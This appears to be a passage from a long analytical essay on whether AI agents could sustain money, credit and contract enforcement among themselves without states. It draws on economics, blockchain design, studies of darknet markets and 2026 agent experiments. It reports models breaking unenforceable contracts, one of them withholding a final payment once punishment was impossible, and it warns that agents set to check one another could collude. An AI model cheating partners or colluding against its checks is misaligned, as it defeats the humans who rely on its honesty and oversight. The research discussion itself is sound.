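King doesn't think habit and scarcity explain all of this. The Swiss dinar strengthened from about 18 to the dollar in May 2002 to about 6 a year later, as Saddam's fall became more likely, and it moved with the price of bets on his removal. People apparently expected a future government to honour the notes, and the occupation authorities did exchange each Swiss dinar at a rate equivalent to 150 Saddam dinars. This makes the Swiss dinar weaker evidence for money without a state than the Somali shilling, because a similar expectation is a less convincing explanation of why Somalis accepted forged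 notes for decades.

Both currencies also had a state to launch them. Bitcoin did not, and people have been paying for it since 2010, although mostly as an investment. This suggests that a token doesn't need a state even at launch, but it is weaker evidence about whether one would work for everyday purchases.

Swiss dinars held their value when nobody could print more of them, but the shilling fell to the cost of printing when anyone with the right contacts could print it. The ledger therefore has to prevent agents from issuing tokens at will. An extra digital token costs almost nothing to create, so tokens issued that way would soon be worth almost nothing.

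### Coins or credit?

A ledger that can do this is also close to the shared record in Kocherlakota's theory. If the record is good enough, agents may not need coins.

Dentler's example shows how much agents might gain from using a full record instead of tokens. With tokens, a sale fails whenever the buyer has none or the seller already has one. With a full record, agents can follow a simpler rule of producing for anyone who wants their product and has always done the same for others. They then trade four times as often, and the average agent's long-run satisfaction is 0.89 instead of 0.22. The rule also requires less patience, since agents need to value the next round at only 0.43 times the present one, compared with 0.6 for tokens. Part of this gap comes from the artificial limit of one token per agent.

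The twelve firms could apply the idea with a credit ledger. Every balance starts at zero. When a firm buys 100 units of computing, its balance goes to −100 and the seller's goes to +100, so the balances always add up to zero and nobody needs coins to make a first purchase. The danger is that a firm could keep buying until it owes 10,000 and then stop working.

*Money is more than memory* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020) reports a similar result among American university students. They played in anonymous pairs within groups of eight. In each round, half of the players could give up 6 points so that their partner gained 16, and the roles then switched. Some groups had four worthless tokens to pass around. Others had a public record of each player's balance, which rose when the player gave help and fell when the player received it. Partners could see only whether the balance was above zero.

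By the last of five games, players gave help 72 per cent of the time with tokens, 60 per cent with the record and 47 per cent with neither. Among students who had taken part before, the figures were about 95, 55 and 29 per cent. The record led to less help than tokens because helping a player who was deep in debt still improved the helper's balance, so players who never helped could keep receiving help. When the experimenters let players create tokens freely, players cooperated even less than with the record.

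These results are consistent with Kocherlakota's theorem, which concerns what is possible and assumes traders who know far more than whether a balance is above zero. AI agents could read a trading partner's whole history in seconds. But the experiment suggests that a credit ledger needs a debt limit, which makes credit much like coins. A ledger that starts each firm at zero and lets it fall to −500 permits exactly the same purchases as one that starts each firm with 500 coins.

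Credit is really different only if a firm's limit depends on its record, so that a reliable firm can borrow 5,000 and a new one can borrow 50. Lending on this basis is probably the main advantage a perfect ledger would give agents, but the advantage disappears if a firm can abandon its debts and come back under a new name.

### Who keeps the ledger?

Each of the twelve firms could keep a copy of the ledger on its own computer. The main danger is that a firm with 100 tokens might spend them twice by reporting one payment to some computers and a conflicting payment to the others.

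They can prevent this with a voting rule. A payment counts once nine of the twelve computers have signed it, and an honest computer never signs two payments that conflict. Any two groups of nine have at least six members in common, so two conflicting payments can both go through only if at least six computers break this rule. The ledger keeps working if up to three computers fail, but all payments stop if four firms refuse to sign. Nine firms acting together could change the rules and award themselves new tokens, and the other three could only leave.

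Twelve computers can agree on payments quickly and with little power. In a common design, they vote twice on each batch of payments, and in each vote every computer sends its vote to the other eleven, which takes 132 messages. On a single site this takes a fraction of a second. If each copy of the ledger runs on a 500-watt server, the whole ledger uses 6 of the site's 20,000 kilowatts. The number of messages rises quickly as computers are added, and 1,200 of them would exchange about 1.4 million messages per vote. Large networks avoid this by using small committees or by combining many signatures into one.

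An open ledger also needs a rule for who gets a vote. One vote per computer wouldn't work, because a single attacker can pretend to be thousands of computers. Bitcoin gives participants influence in proportion to the computing work they do, which uses electricity. Ethereum, another large blockchain, switched in 2022 to giving participants votes in proportion to the tokens they deposit, which they can lose for cheating. The switch cut its electricity use by more than 99 per cent.

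In both systems, anyone who obtains enough of the scarce resource can corrupt the record. In May 2018, attackers with a majority of the computing power behind Bitcoin Gold, a small offshoot of Bitcoin, spent about $18 million worth of coins twice. A young agent economy's ledger would also be small. Deposits might not protect it from a government that wanted to destroy it, because the government would accept losing its own deposit to do so.

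The nine-vote rule is safe only if the firms don't all go wrong together. Twelve firms that run copies of one model have the same blind spots, so a message that tricks one of them into signing might trick nine. The firms' computers are also all on one site, where the human-owned company could unplug them. Copies of the ledger kept elsewhere would preserve the record, but the firms would still lose the use of their chips.

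### A token that buys electricity

Today's AI agents mostly pay each other in dollar stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and promises to redeem for dollars. The agents therefore depend on that company, its banks and the law. The twelve firms could instead promise to redeem tokens for something they produce themselves.

Their 10,000 chips supply 240,000 chip-hours a day, and each chip-hour uses 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity. If the power firm promises to redeem every token for 2 kilowatt-hours, this can eliminate the outcome in the search model where the token is worthless. If an agent can redeem a token in the next round for electricity worth 0.3 units of satisfaction, the token is worth at least 0.21 now. The agent gives up only 0.2 to earn the token, so it should accept it even if it expects every other seller to refuse.

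The promise to redeem tokens creates the same problems that banks face. With 2.4 million tokens in circulation, holders would have claims on ten days of the plant's entire output. If they all tried to redeem at once, most would have to wait, and the fear of waiting could itself start a run.

The firms would also need a way to make the power firm keep its promises. Dentler makes this point about stablecoins, whose holders rely on regulators because an accurate ledger can't stop an issuer from taking the reserves and disappearing. The other firms could threaten to refuse the power firm's tokens in future, but the threat would be weak because they can't run without its electricity. Someone would also have to measure how much electricity it delivers. Xu suggests smart meters that report to the blockchain, but a false reading would put a false entry on the blockchain.

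A token redeemable for computing time has the same problems, and it is a less steady unit than electricity because it loses value as technology improves. If new chips do twice as much work per hour every two years, an hour on one of today's chips may be worth about half as much two years from now. Agents could still use such a token for payments, but they would be unwise to save in it.

Redemption also makes the money depend on the panels. If the company that holds the deeds removes the panels, the electricity token loses its backing the same day. An unbacked token could survive if the firms had computers elsewhere and still had something to sell. A redeemable token is therefore safer against a loss of confidence but more vulnerable to the loss of the panels.

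The firms might be able to get some of both by starting with a redeemable token and dropping the promise to redeem it once everyone was used to it. The Somali shilling began in roughly this way. In 1962 its notes replaced an older currency one for one and, unlike earlier notes in the territory, carried no promise of redemption. Somalis widely accepted them within a year.

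## Can AI agents enforce agreements without courts?

The argument's third premise is that agents can make each other keep agreements without courts. Suppose two of the twelve firms trade once a day. One sends an hour of computing and the other sends a piece of software, but either could cheat by sending something worthless. If both are honest, each gets R = 3 units of satisfaction. If both cheat, each gets P = 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets T = 5 and the honest firm gets S = 0.

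Game theorists call any game with T > R > P > S a prisoner's dilemma. In a single exchange, each firm does better by cheating whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 1, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

Repeated trade can change this. Suppose the trade has no known last day, and each firm stays honest until the other cheats, then cheats forever. Let δ be the value of a unit of satisfaction tomorrow compared with one today. Staying honest is worth

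R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A firm that cheats gets T once and P on every later day, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

T − R is what a firm gains today by cheating, and T − P is how much its payoff falls afterwards. With these numbers the condition is δ ≥ 2/4 = 0.5, so the firms can cooperate if they value tomorrow's payoff at least half as much as today's. The threat is believable because once each firm expects the other to cheat, neither gains by being honest.

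Even firms that trade daily can fall below the threshold of 0.5, because δ also has to include the chance that trading ends. If the firms value tomorrow at 0.99 of today but see an even chance that somebody will switch off the site overnight, δ is only 0.495 and both do better by cheating. Slow detection also raises the threshold. If the victim takes ten days to notice, the cheat collects 5 ten times before the punishment starts, and the required δ rises to the tenth root of 0.5, about 0.93.

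Recent models respond to these incentives roughly as the theory predicts. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out supply contracts over eleven weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. No court could enforce the contracts, and each model's only instruction was to maximise its own gains. Its partner was a program that kept the contract for as long as the model did.

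The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived, when the supplier could no longer punish it. The rates fell to between about 3 and 13 per cent when the experimenters told the models that they would deal with the same partner again, or told them not to be the first to cheat. So agents like these probably need something to hold them to their agreements, but quite simple incentives seem to work.

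### Deposits

Agents can also make cheating unprofitable in a single exchange. Suppose each firm puts a deposit B into a smart contract and loses it if it cheats. Cheating an honest partner then brings 5 − B instead of 5, so any deposit above T − R = 2 makes honesty the better choice even if the firms never meet again. Repeated trade reduces the deposit needed. At δ = 0.4, future trade alone is not enough to keep the firms honest, but adding a deposit of about 0.67 is.

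The smart contract in Xu's example replaces both a court and an escrow agent by holding the fee until it receives proof of the work. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes having an evaluator check evidence of the work before the contract releases the fee. For riskier jobs, the agent doing the work would also lock up collateral, and an underwriter would promise to compensate the customer in return for a premium.

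Automatic enforcement seems to help. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of mostly small or older models played a board game in which players often needed each other's coloured counters to reach the goal. When players could only promise to help, they failed to keep about a third of their promises, and pairs earned an average of 77 per cent of the possible points. Pairs earned 89 per cent when contracts moved the counters automatically.

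Contracts written in ordinary language and judged by another model worked less well. On boards where each player needed the other, both players reached the goal in 79 per cent of games with a contract in code, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with a contract in ordinary language. The models apparently relied too heavily on the written agreement and turned down other trades they needed.

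A contract in code has a different weakness. It runs as written, even if the code contains a mistake. In 2016, an attacker exploited a mistake in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, and withdrew tokens worth about $50 million. Most of Ethereum's users then agreed to change the ledger and return the money, in effect overruling the contract as an appeals court might.

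Suppose one of the twelve firms wants to borrow 1,000 tokens from another for a week and repay 1,050. A smart contract can fully secure the loan if the borrower deposits 1,050 tokens, but a firm that had 1,050 tokens wouldn't need the loan. The borrower could instead deposit another asset on the ledger, such as prepaid electricity worth 1,300 tokens, which the contract could sell if the borrower doesn't repay. This only helps a firm that is short of tokens but owns enough other assets.

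Without collateral, the lender has to rely on the borrower's wish to borrow again. Suppose access to credit is worth 20 tokens a week to the borrower, and the borrower values a token next week at 0.99 of a token now. Losing that access forever would cost it 20 × 0.99/0.01 = 1,980 tokens, so it does better to repay the 1,050. If it values a token next week at 0.98 of a token now, the loss is only 980 tokens, and it does better to keep the money.

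### Agents that read each other's code

A program may be able to inspect a trading partner's code, whereas a merchant can't inspect a partner's intentions. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing what to do. One program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise cheats. If both firms submit it, both get 3. A firm that switches to any other program makes its partner cheat, and then gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. The firms can therefore cooperate in a single exchange without posting deposits or expecting to trade again.

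Cooperation breaks down very easily when it requires two programs to have identical code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program is enough to make the other cheat. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without having identical code and never cooperate with one that cheats.

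*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program that searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and cheats otherwise. It is not obvious that two copies of this program would cooperate, because each does so only if it can prove that the other will.

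The two programs cooperate if the maximum proof length they search is large enough. This follows from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be "both programs cooperate". A short enough proof of X would make both programs cooperate, so X would be true. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that a short enough proof of X exists, and both programs find it.

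Programs can also simulate each other instead of proving things about each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its partner and copies what the partner does in the simulation. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 runs on average.

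All of these designs assume that a program can see the code its partner will actually run and work out what that code will do. Nobody can prove how a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters will behave. Two agents might instead hand a decision to a short program that both can check, such as one that repays a loan on a certain date. Each agent could then show the other that it was running the agreed program by using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that can prove which program it runs and keep keys secret from the machine's operator.

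Sealed environments can be breached. In 2025, researchers built a device for under $1,000 that extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's versions by tapping a server's memory. They needed physical access to the server, which firms on a shared site might well have.

Even partial knowledge of a partner may help agents cooperate. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, simple programs cooperated more as they received more information about each other. The team sees this as a danger, because agents that humans have set to check one another could collude instead.

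### A smart contract cannot check a delivery

Computer scientists have largely solved the problem of fair exchange for digital goods. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) describes FairSwap, a protocol in which the buyer gets a file if and only if the seller gets paid. The seller sends the encrypted file, then publishes the key to collect the payment. If the file is wrong, the buyer can get the money back by sending the smart contract a short proof.

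This doesn't work for a physical object. If one firm sells another a chip for 1,000 tokens, the contract can hold the tokens, but a program on a ledger can't check whether the chip arrived.

*Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes a contract that tries to enforce a sale through double deposits. For an item priced at 1,000 tokens, the buyer and seller each deposit 2,000. Once the buyer confirms delivery, the buyer gets back 1,000 and the seller gets 3,000. If the buyer never confirms, all 4,000 stay locked, so a buyer who has received the item loses 1,000 tokens by refusing to confirm.

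But a buyer that receives nothing has the same incentive to confirm delivery, because confirming costs it 1,000 tokens overall and staying silent costs 2,000. A seller that expects the buyer to confirm anyway can keep the chip and wait for its 3,000 tokens. The deposits deter this only if the buyer is willing to lose another 1,000 to punish the seller, perhaps to show future sellers that it will. The paper proves that the contract's code works correctly if both parties follow the protocol to the end, but a dishonest seller would not follow it.

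The contract therefore needs a trustworthy report from a source outside the ledger, which blockchain developers call an *oracle*. The chip could supply some of the evidence, because many AI chips can sign messages with a built-in secret key. A signed message from the buyer's rack would show that a genuine chip was running, but the seller could keep the chip and forward its messages over the network. ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding work on this kind of problem. Its *Scaling Trust* (2026) says that digital security tools are not enough for agents that deal with the physical world, where they need to know whether a sensor reading is authentic or a factory did what it claims.

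Other agents could act as witnesses. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) records a February 2026 Moltbook post in which an agent proposed an escrow contract where neutral arbitrators put down collateral and settle disputes. Five of the other firms could check the buyer's rack with their own cameras, and the contract could follow the majority's report. The seller would then need to bribe three witnesses to get paid for a 1,000-token chip it never sent. Fining whoever disagrees with the majority would not help, because the three liars would be the majority. But three bribes would cost more than the chip is worth if each witness expects to earn more than 334 tokens from future work as a witness and would lose that work if caught lying.

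So the witnesses have the same reason to be honest as the traders in the repeated game, and someone still has to find out when they lie. Lies are easier to detect among twelve firms in one building than among strangers on different continents.

### Merchants, fairs and diamonds

Even on one site, two firms may not trade with each other every day. If the twelve firms pair off at random each day, any two meet on average once every eleven days. The required δ then rises from 0.5 to 11/12, about 0.92, if only the victim punishes a cheat, but stays at 0.5 if all eleven other firms do. Several human trading communities seem to have relied on this kind of group punishment.

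The best-known case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Cairo might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could sell them, report a lower price and keep the difference. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, argues that agents stayed honest mainly because they risked losing business with the whole community. In his model, each merchant has a selfish reason to join a boycott. An agent with a record of cheating can't expect much work from others, so he has less to lose by cheating again and would need higher pay to stay honest.

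About a thousand years ago, a trader in Jerusalem called Abūn ben Sadaqa was accused of embezzling another Maghribi trader's money. He wrote that nobody would do business with him, and complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters. Greif also reports that about 15 per cent of the content of the traders' surviving letters is about how other traders behaved.

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), Edwards and Ogilvie argued that this account leaves out the courts. The Maghribi traders used Jewish courts and could appeal to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Their paper's 2012 version concludes that the traders combined reputation with the law, much as European merchants did, and that no closed coalition existed.

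Greif replied that he had never denied that the traders used courts. He asks whether courts could keep a distant agent honest. In all the secondary sources his critics cite, he counts only four disputes about such agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. This is good evidence that merchants rarely sued their agents, but weaker evidence that courts didn't matter, because an effective threat to sue rarely has to be carried out. Greif thinks that courts publicised cheating, registered agreements and settled simple debts, which probably made boycotts less frequent.

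In a 1990 model by Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast, traders don't have to know each other's histories because a single judge keeps the records. The model concerns the "law merchant", the commercial rules and private judges of medieval Europe, particularly at the Champagne fairs. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a small fee to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments. A trader who has asked can later complain of being cheated, and the judge can award damages. The judge has no power to seize anything, but a cheat pays the damages because nobody will trade with someone who has an unpaid judgment.

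A ledger could easily keep the records for agents. The model shows that such a system can work, but a similar objection applies to it as history. In a separate article, Edwards and Ogilvie argued that the counts of Champagne kept order at the fairs and provided courts that enforced contracts.

New York's diamond dealers are a modern case. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described in 1992 how they made large deals by word of mouth and took disputes to their club's arbitrators. The club could post a defaulter's picture, notify diamond exchanges around the world and expel the member. Many dealers also belonged to close-knit Orthodox Jewish communities, so a cheat risked losing his standing there as well as business. Yet New York courts will enforce an arbitrator's award, and the police protect the dealers from robbery.

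Much of the enforcement in all three cases was private, but none of them shows that private enforcement would have been enough without a state. Boycotts also fail if a cheat can return under a new name, which is far easier for an AI agent than it was for Abūn.

### Who would repossess the chips?

Hadfield and Koh argue that markets need many legal rules, including property and contract law, to work well. AI agents would need similar support, such as registered identities, records of past behaviour and digital institutions to settle disputes. If agents were responsible for their own debts, they would also need assets that a court or a comparable digital institution could seize.

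The twelve firms could supply most of this list themselves. Each knows who the others are, and their ledger records every payment. Three firms with no stake in the outcome could judge disputes that a contract doesn't cover, such as one over a chip that runs at only 80 per cent of its normal speed.

Seizing physical assets is harder. Suppose the firm that borrowed 1,000 tokens pledged ten of its chips as collateral and then stopped paying. The contract can change the ledger to show that the lender owns the chips, but the chips stay in the borrower's rack and keep running the borrower's programs. The firm that runs the building could send a robot to move them, or the power firm could cut power to the rack until the borrower paid.

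This would probably work against most of the firms. But the tribunal would depend on the power firm to enforce its rulings, and the other firms would need a way to control it. They could design each rack's switch to disconnect only with nine firms' signatures, though the power firm could still cut the cable further up. Their main leverage is that they buy its electricity and run the software it needs. If their business is worth 1,000 tokens a day to the power firm, and it values each day's business at 99% of the day before, losing them would cost it 99,000 tokens. It would have no reason to cheat for less than that, unless it could sell the electricity to somebody outside the site.

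## Can reputation work among agents that can be copied and renamed?

Reputation supports trade by making a trader's future income depend on how it behaves now. This works only if the trader keeps one identity long enough for its record to follow it, others report honestly on what it did, and bad reports reduce its income. The twelve firms know each other, but a stranger on an open market can create a new pair of keys, and so a new name, in a fraction of a second.

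### What a fresh start costs

Suppose an agent in such a market sells research reports for 10 tokens each. A real report costs 6 tokens to produce and a fake costs nothing. An established seller has 50 customers a day, so it earns 200 tokens a day from real reports and could earn 500 from fakes. Customers notice the fakes overnight and stop buying from that name. If the seller can return the next morning under a new name and sell just as many, it earns the most by cheating every day.

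Customers could protect themselves by buying less from newcomers. Suppose a new name can sell only 10 reports a day for its first two days. A seller that cheats once and takes a new name gains 300 tokens, but then earns 40 a day instead of 200 for two days, leaving it 20 tokens worse off. However, every honest newcomer also loses 320 tokens.

A deposit avoids most of this cost, because an honest seller gets the money back when it leaves. A seller that sells fakes forfeits the deposit, so the deposit has to be larger than everything the seller could gain before customers notice. If they notice after one day, the deposit has to be more than 300 tokens, and if they take ten days, more than 3,000.

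Friedman and Resnick (2001) prove in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that, without deposits or fees, honest newcomers can hardly avoid starting at a disadvantage. In their model, strangers meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 2 and its victim loses 1. Some players leave after each round and newcomers replace them. Everybody can cooperate if nobody can change names. They could still do so when new names are free, under the threat that a single act of cheating ends cooperation for good, but then one malicious player or one typing error would end cooperation across the whole market.

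Under a sturdier rule, newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, established players have to cheat in about 58 per cent of these meetings to deter players from starting again under a new name. The average player then gets 0.95 per round instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large market where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better. The loss grows with turnover, reaching about 14 per cent if a quarter of the players leave each round. That could matter for AI agents, since people often create one for a single job.

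Friedman and Resnick also consider entry fees, but a fee high enough to deter rich players keeps poor ones out. They point out that a deposit needs some authority to decide who has cheated.

### Drug dealers with good ratings

Online drug markets are a useful test because their traders cannot sue each other and can change names easily. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2021) studies two markets that together had more than 90 per cent of this trade in 2014 and 2015. Buyers rated sellers, much as on eBay. Sellers could also offer escrow, in which the market held the buyer's bitcoin until the package arrived.

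In March 2015 the administrators of one of these markets, Evolution, closed the site and took about $34 million of their users' money. Sellers who moved to its rival, Agora, had to open new accounts with no ratings. Eschenbaum and Liebert identified these sellers by the encryption keys the sellers had published. The sellers' prices fell by up to 9 per cent and took about three months to recover, the same time a new seller needed to build up a high rating. The average seller lost $4,800 in revenue.

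Most of these sellers had good records, yet they faced the distrust of newcomers that Friedman and Resnick describe as dues. Buyers could have identified them by their keys, but their old ratings evidently did not fully carry over. A ledger shared by many markets might preserve more of those ratings.

Better-rated sellers also charged more and sold faster, according to a summary of Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017) by NSCR, a Dutch institute for crime research. This is good evidence that reputation can work where traders can easily change names and have no courts to turn to. It is weaker evidence about large deals, because a buyer who orders a gram of cocaine risks little on each purchase.

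The market operators who held escrow money were less reliable than the dealers. The Evolution market had a reputation for stability and professionalism until the week it closed. In 2013 the administrator of Sheep Marketplace vanished with $100 million, according to *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019). Abacus, the largest Western market that took bitcoin, went offline in early July 2025 after users complained of delayed withdrawals. CyberInsider's *Largest Western Darknet Market Abacus Vanishes in Suspected Exit Scam* leaves open whether the operators took the money or the police secretly seized the site. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Abacus Market Shutters After Exit Scam, Say Experts*, the analysis company TRM Labs suggests that the operators left because police had just seized a rival. Operators who expect the police to shut them down soon have little future income to protect,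 and a good reputation only increases the escrow money they can take.

A smart contract could hold the escrow money instead, though it would still need an honest report of each delivery.

### One agent with fifty names

A cheat can get around the limit of 10 reports for each new name by opening 50 names on the same morning and selling 10 fakes under each, for a total of 5,000 tokens if it finds enough customers. It can also use the names to post favorable reviews of one another, or to pose as independent witnesses to a delivery. Computer scientists call this use of many false identities a *Sybil attack*.

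In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur asks how a computer could establish that two strangers on a network are separate parties. The only direct test is to demand something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. If that is an agent with one chip, the twelve firms' site could pass as 10,000 agents. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, or one party could pass it repeatedly under different names.

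Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs three existing members to vouch for it, three dishonest members can vouch for any number of agents that don't exist. Douceur concludes that in any large, realistic network, only a trusted authority can ensure that each participant has only one identity. Bitcoin and Ethereum avoid needing such an authority by counting computing work or deposits instead of names. That works better for votes on a ledger than for reviews, because it would give richer reviewers more weight even when they lie.

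Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution also needs an authority. An intermediary would issue each person one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier per market, using cryptography to avoid learning which identifier belongs to whom. Neither argument requires the authority to be human, so the twelve firms could set one up. But it is less clear what should receive a single identifier when the traders are software rather than people.

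### What does a record belong to?

If a thousand copies of an agent run the same model with the same instructions, a fault in one is probably present in all of them, so customers learn most when the copies share a track record. But if the copies have different owners, each owner can cheat and leave the others to bear most of the damage to their shared reputation.

An agent can also keep its name and reputation after it has changed. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about agents whose owners have died, describes how an agent's model can change and its memories build up while its wallet keeps paying as before. An owner could build a good record with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. Starting a new record after every update would be more accurate, but the agent would face a newcomer's dues each time.

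Reputation is difficult for agents partly because a track record has two uses. It helps customers predict how an agent will behave, so it should be tied to the model and its instructions. It also gives somebody a reason to behave well, which works only if it is tied to whoever receives the money. With people, the one who acts and the one who is paid are nearly always the same. With agents they can differ, so customers may need test results for each version of the model and a deposit from whoever controls the wallet.

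### Half a million registered agents

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for keeping agents' reputation records on a public blockchain, and its registries went live in January 2026. An identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a description of its services. A reputation registry stores customers' scores. A third registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, such as redoing the job. The owner can sell the token, so a buyer can acquire a good record without having earned it.

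By October 2026 the registries contained more than 550,000 agents, according to Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the first 173,000 or so, on three blockchains, and found that few of them offered anything:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid description and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
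| Reviewers who appear to be part of a coordinated group | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of pushing an agent's score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

An owner cannot rate its own agent from the wallet that holds the token, but it can from a new wallet. At least 98.7 per cent of ratings on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a job. Scores could also fall outside the range of 0 to 100. The most-rated agent averaged 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

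Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from the same source. This method may overstate the abuse, because unrelated people can get their first coins from the same exchange. The cost of faking a score doesn't depend on this method, and on Base it was 1/259 of the payments a typical agent had received.

Ethereum's early draft of the standard stated that Sybil attacks were still possible and left others to work out which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues recommend that reviewers show proof of payment or put down a stake that they lose if they lie. Proof of payment alone would not be enough, because an agent can pay itself from a second wallet and keep the money.

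AgentValve limits how much a cheat can take, without trying to count identities. Each agent caps how much it trusts each agent it knows, and a payment to a stranger has to follow a chain of these trust links. The payment uses up trust along the chain. A good report from the buyer restores that trust, and a bad one removes it permanently. Suppose honest agents trust an attacker's agents with 20 tokens in total. Every payment from an honest buyer to the attacker has to use some of that trust, so the honest agents can have at most 20 tokens at risk, whether the attacker has one name or 10,000.

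An attacker that first earns a lot of trust can still take a lot. The chains also need a starting point, and Zhang and colleagues use a set of agents that they assume to be honest. Twelve firms that know each other could serve as that set, at least for agents willing to trust them.

### Trusting the chip instead of the agent

A new agent with no record could instead show customers which program it runs by running it in a trusted execution environment. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how customers can check this. The customer sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and a fingerprint of the program. The customer then checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the fingerprint matches a program the customer trusts, and that the number is the one it sent, which rules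 out an old report.

An agent that is one minute old can then be as credible as one that has run the same program for years, without first having to build a track record. As with agents that read each other's code, this works better for a short program than for a language model, because a customer who knows exactly which model is running may still get a bad report from it.

The signature check depends on a human-run company. For Intel's chips, *Proof of Cloud* (2025) traces the signature to certificates that an Intel service issues for each machine. AMD puts a unique key in each processor at the factory, and *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) describes a chain of certificates that ends with AMD. Even the decentralised network in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) sends its machines' reports to Intel to be checked.

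Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that nothing in the design stops a chip maker, perhaps colluding with a spy agency, from certifying a fake environment, which could then join a network unnoticed. Other people may also get hold of the keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind these reports from one generation of AMD's server chips.

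A chip maker's certificate is a kind of human recognition, since the company declares a chip genuine and everyone else relies on that declaration. If Intel and AMD withdrew the certificates of chips in AI-run data centres, agents could agree to keep honouring them, as people in northern Iraq kept using banknotes that their central bank had withdrawn. They could not do this for new chips that never had a certificate, because an agent cannot tell remotely whether an unknown key belongs to a real chip or to a program imitating one. Agents could replace the maker's signature with their own only if they made the chips themselves or had somebody they trusted inspect each one.

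## What happens when AI agents are left to trade with each other?

The argument's fifth premise is that agents keep a market working if people leave them to trade with each other. In 2026 several groups tested parts of this premise by putting language models into small simulated economies. The experimenters wrote the rules for all of these economies, so how strongly the results support the premise depends largely on which institutions the agents had to create themselves.

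### Six agents and a daily energy bill

Lingyun Zhang and Shang Shang tried to supply as little as possible in *AI Agent Economics*. They ran 24 simulated worlds of up to 25 days, each with six identical agents. Every agent started with 38 units of energy, and its balance changed each day like this:

new balance = old balance − 3 − 0.08 × (calls to its model) + pay + energy received − energy given away.

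An agent that reached zero energy shut down for good. New energy came only from three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could send messages, stand for election and give each other energy, but they had no instructions about whom to help or what to trade. The experimenters chose the puzzles and set the rewards, and the puzzles' official software checked every solution.

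In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers totaling 135 units. Thirty-four went to agents that could not have paid the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients were still running after the charge. Some transfers were loans, which the borrowers repaid.

Most of the agents shut down, even though there was enough work to keep them all running. The puzzles in each world offered 70 units of energy a day, and its six agents used only about 29. But the agents solved just 62 puzzles across all 12 worlds, and the energy they earned covered about a quarter of what they used. They ran for 791 of a possible 1,800 agent-days, so at most 31 of the 72 agents could have reached the last day. The number was probably much lower, since the starting energy alone kept an average agent running for about eight days. In four further worlds, where the experimenters removed the instruction to survive, all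 24 agents shut down.

Zhang and Shang also ran one world without any puzzles. Its agents sent 83 messages and held elections but transferred nothing, which might mean that agents need productive work before they trade. The evidence for this is thin, because two of the 12 worlds with puzzles had no transfers either. The agents without puzzles also shut down because they hit a limit on model calls while they still had energy, so a gift of energy would not have saved any of them.

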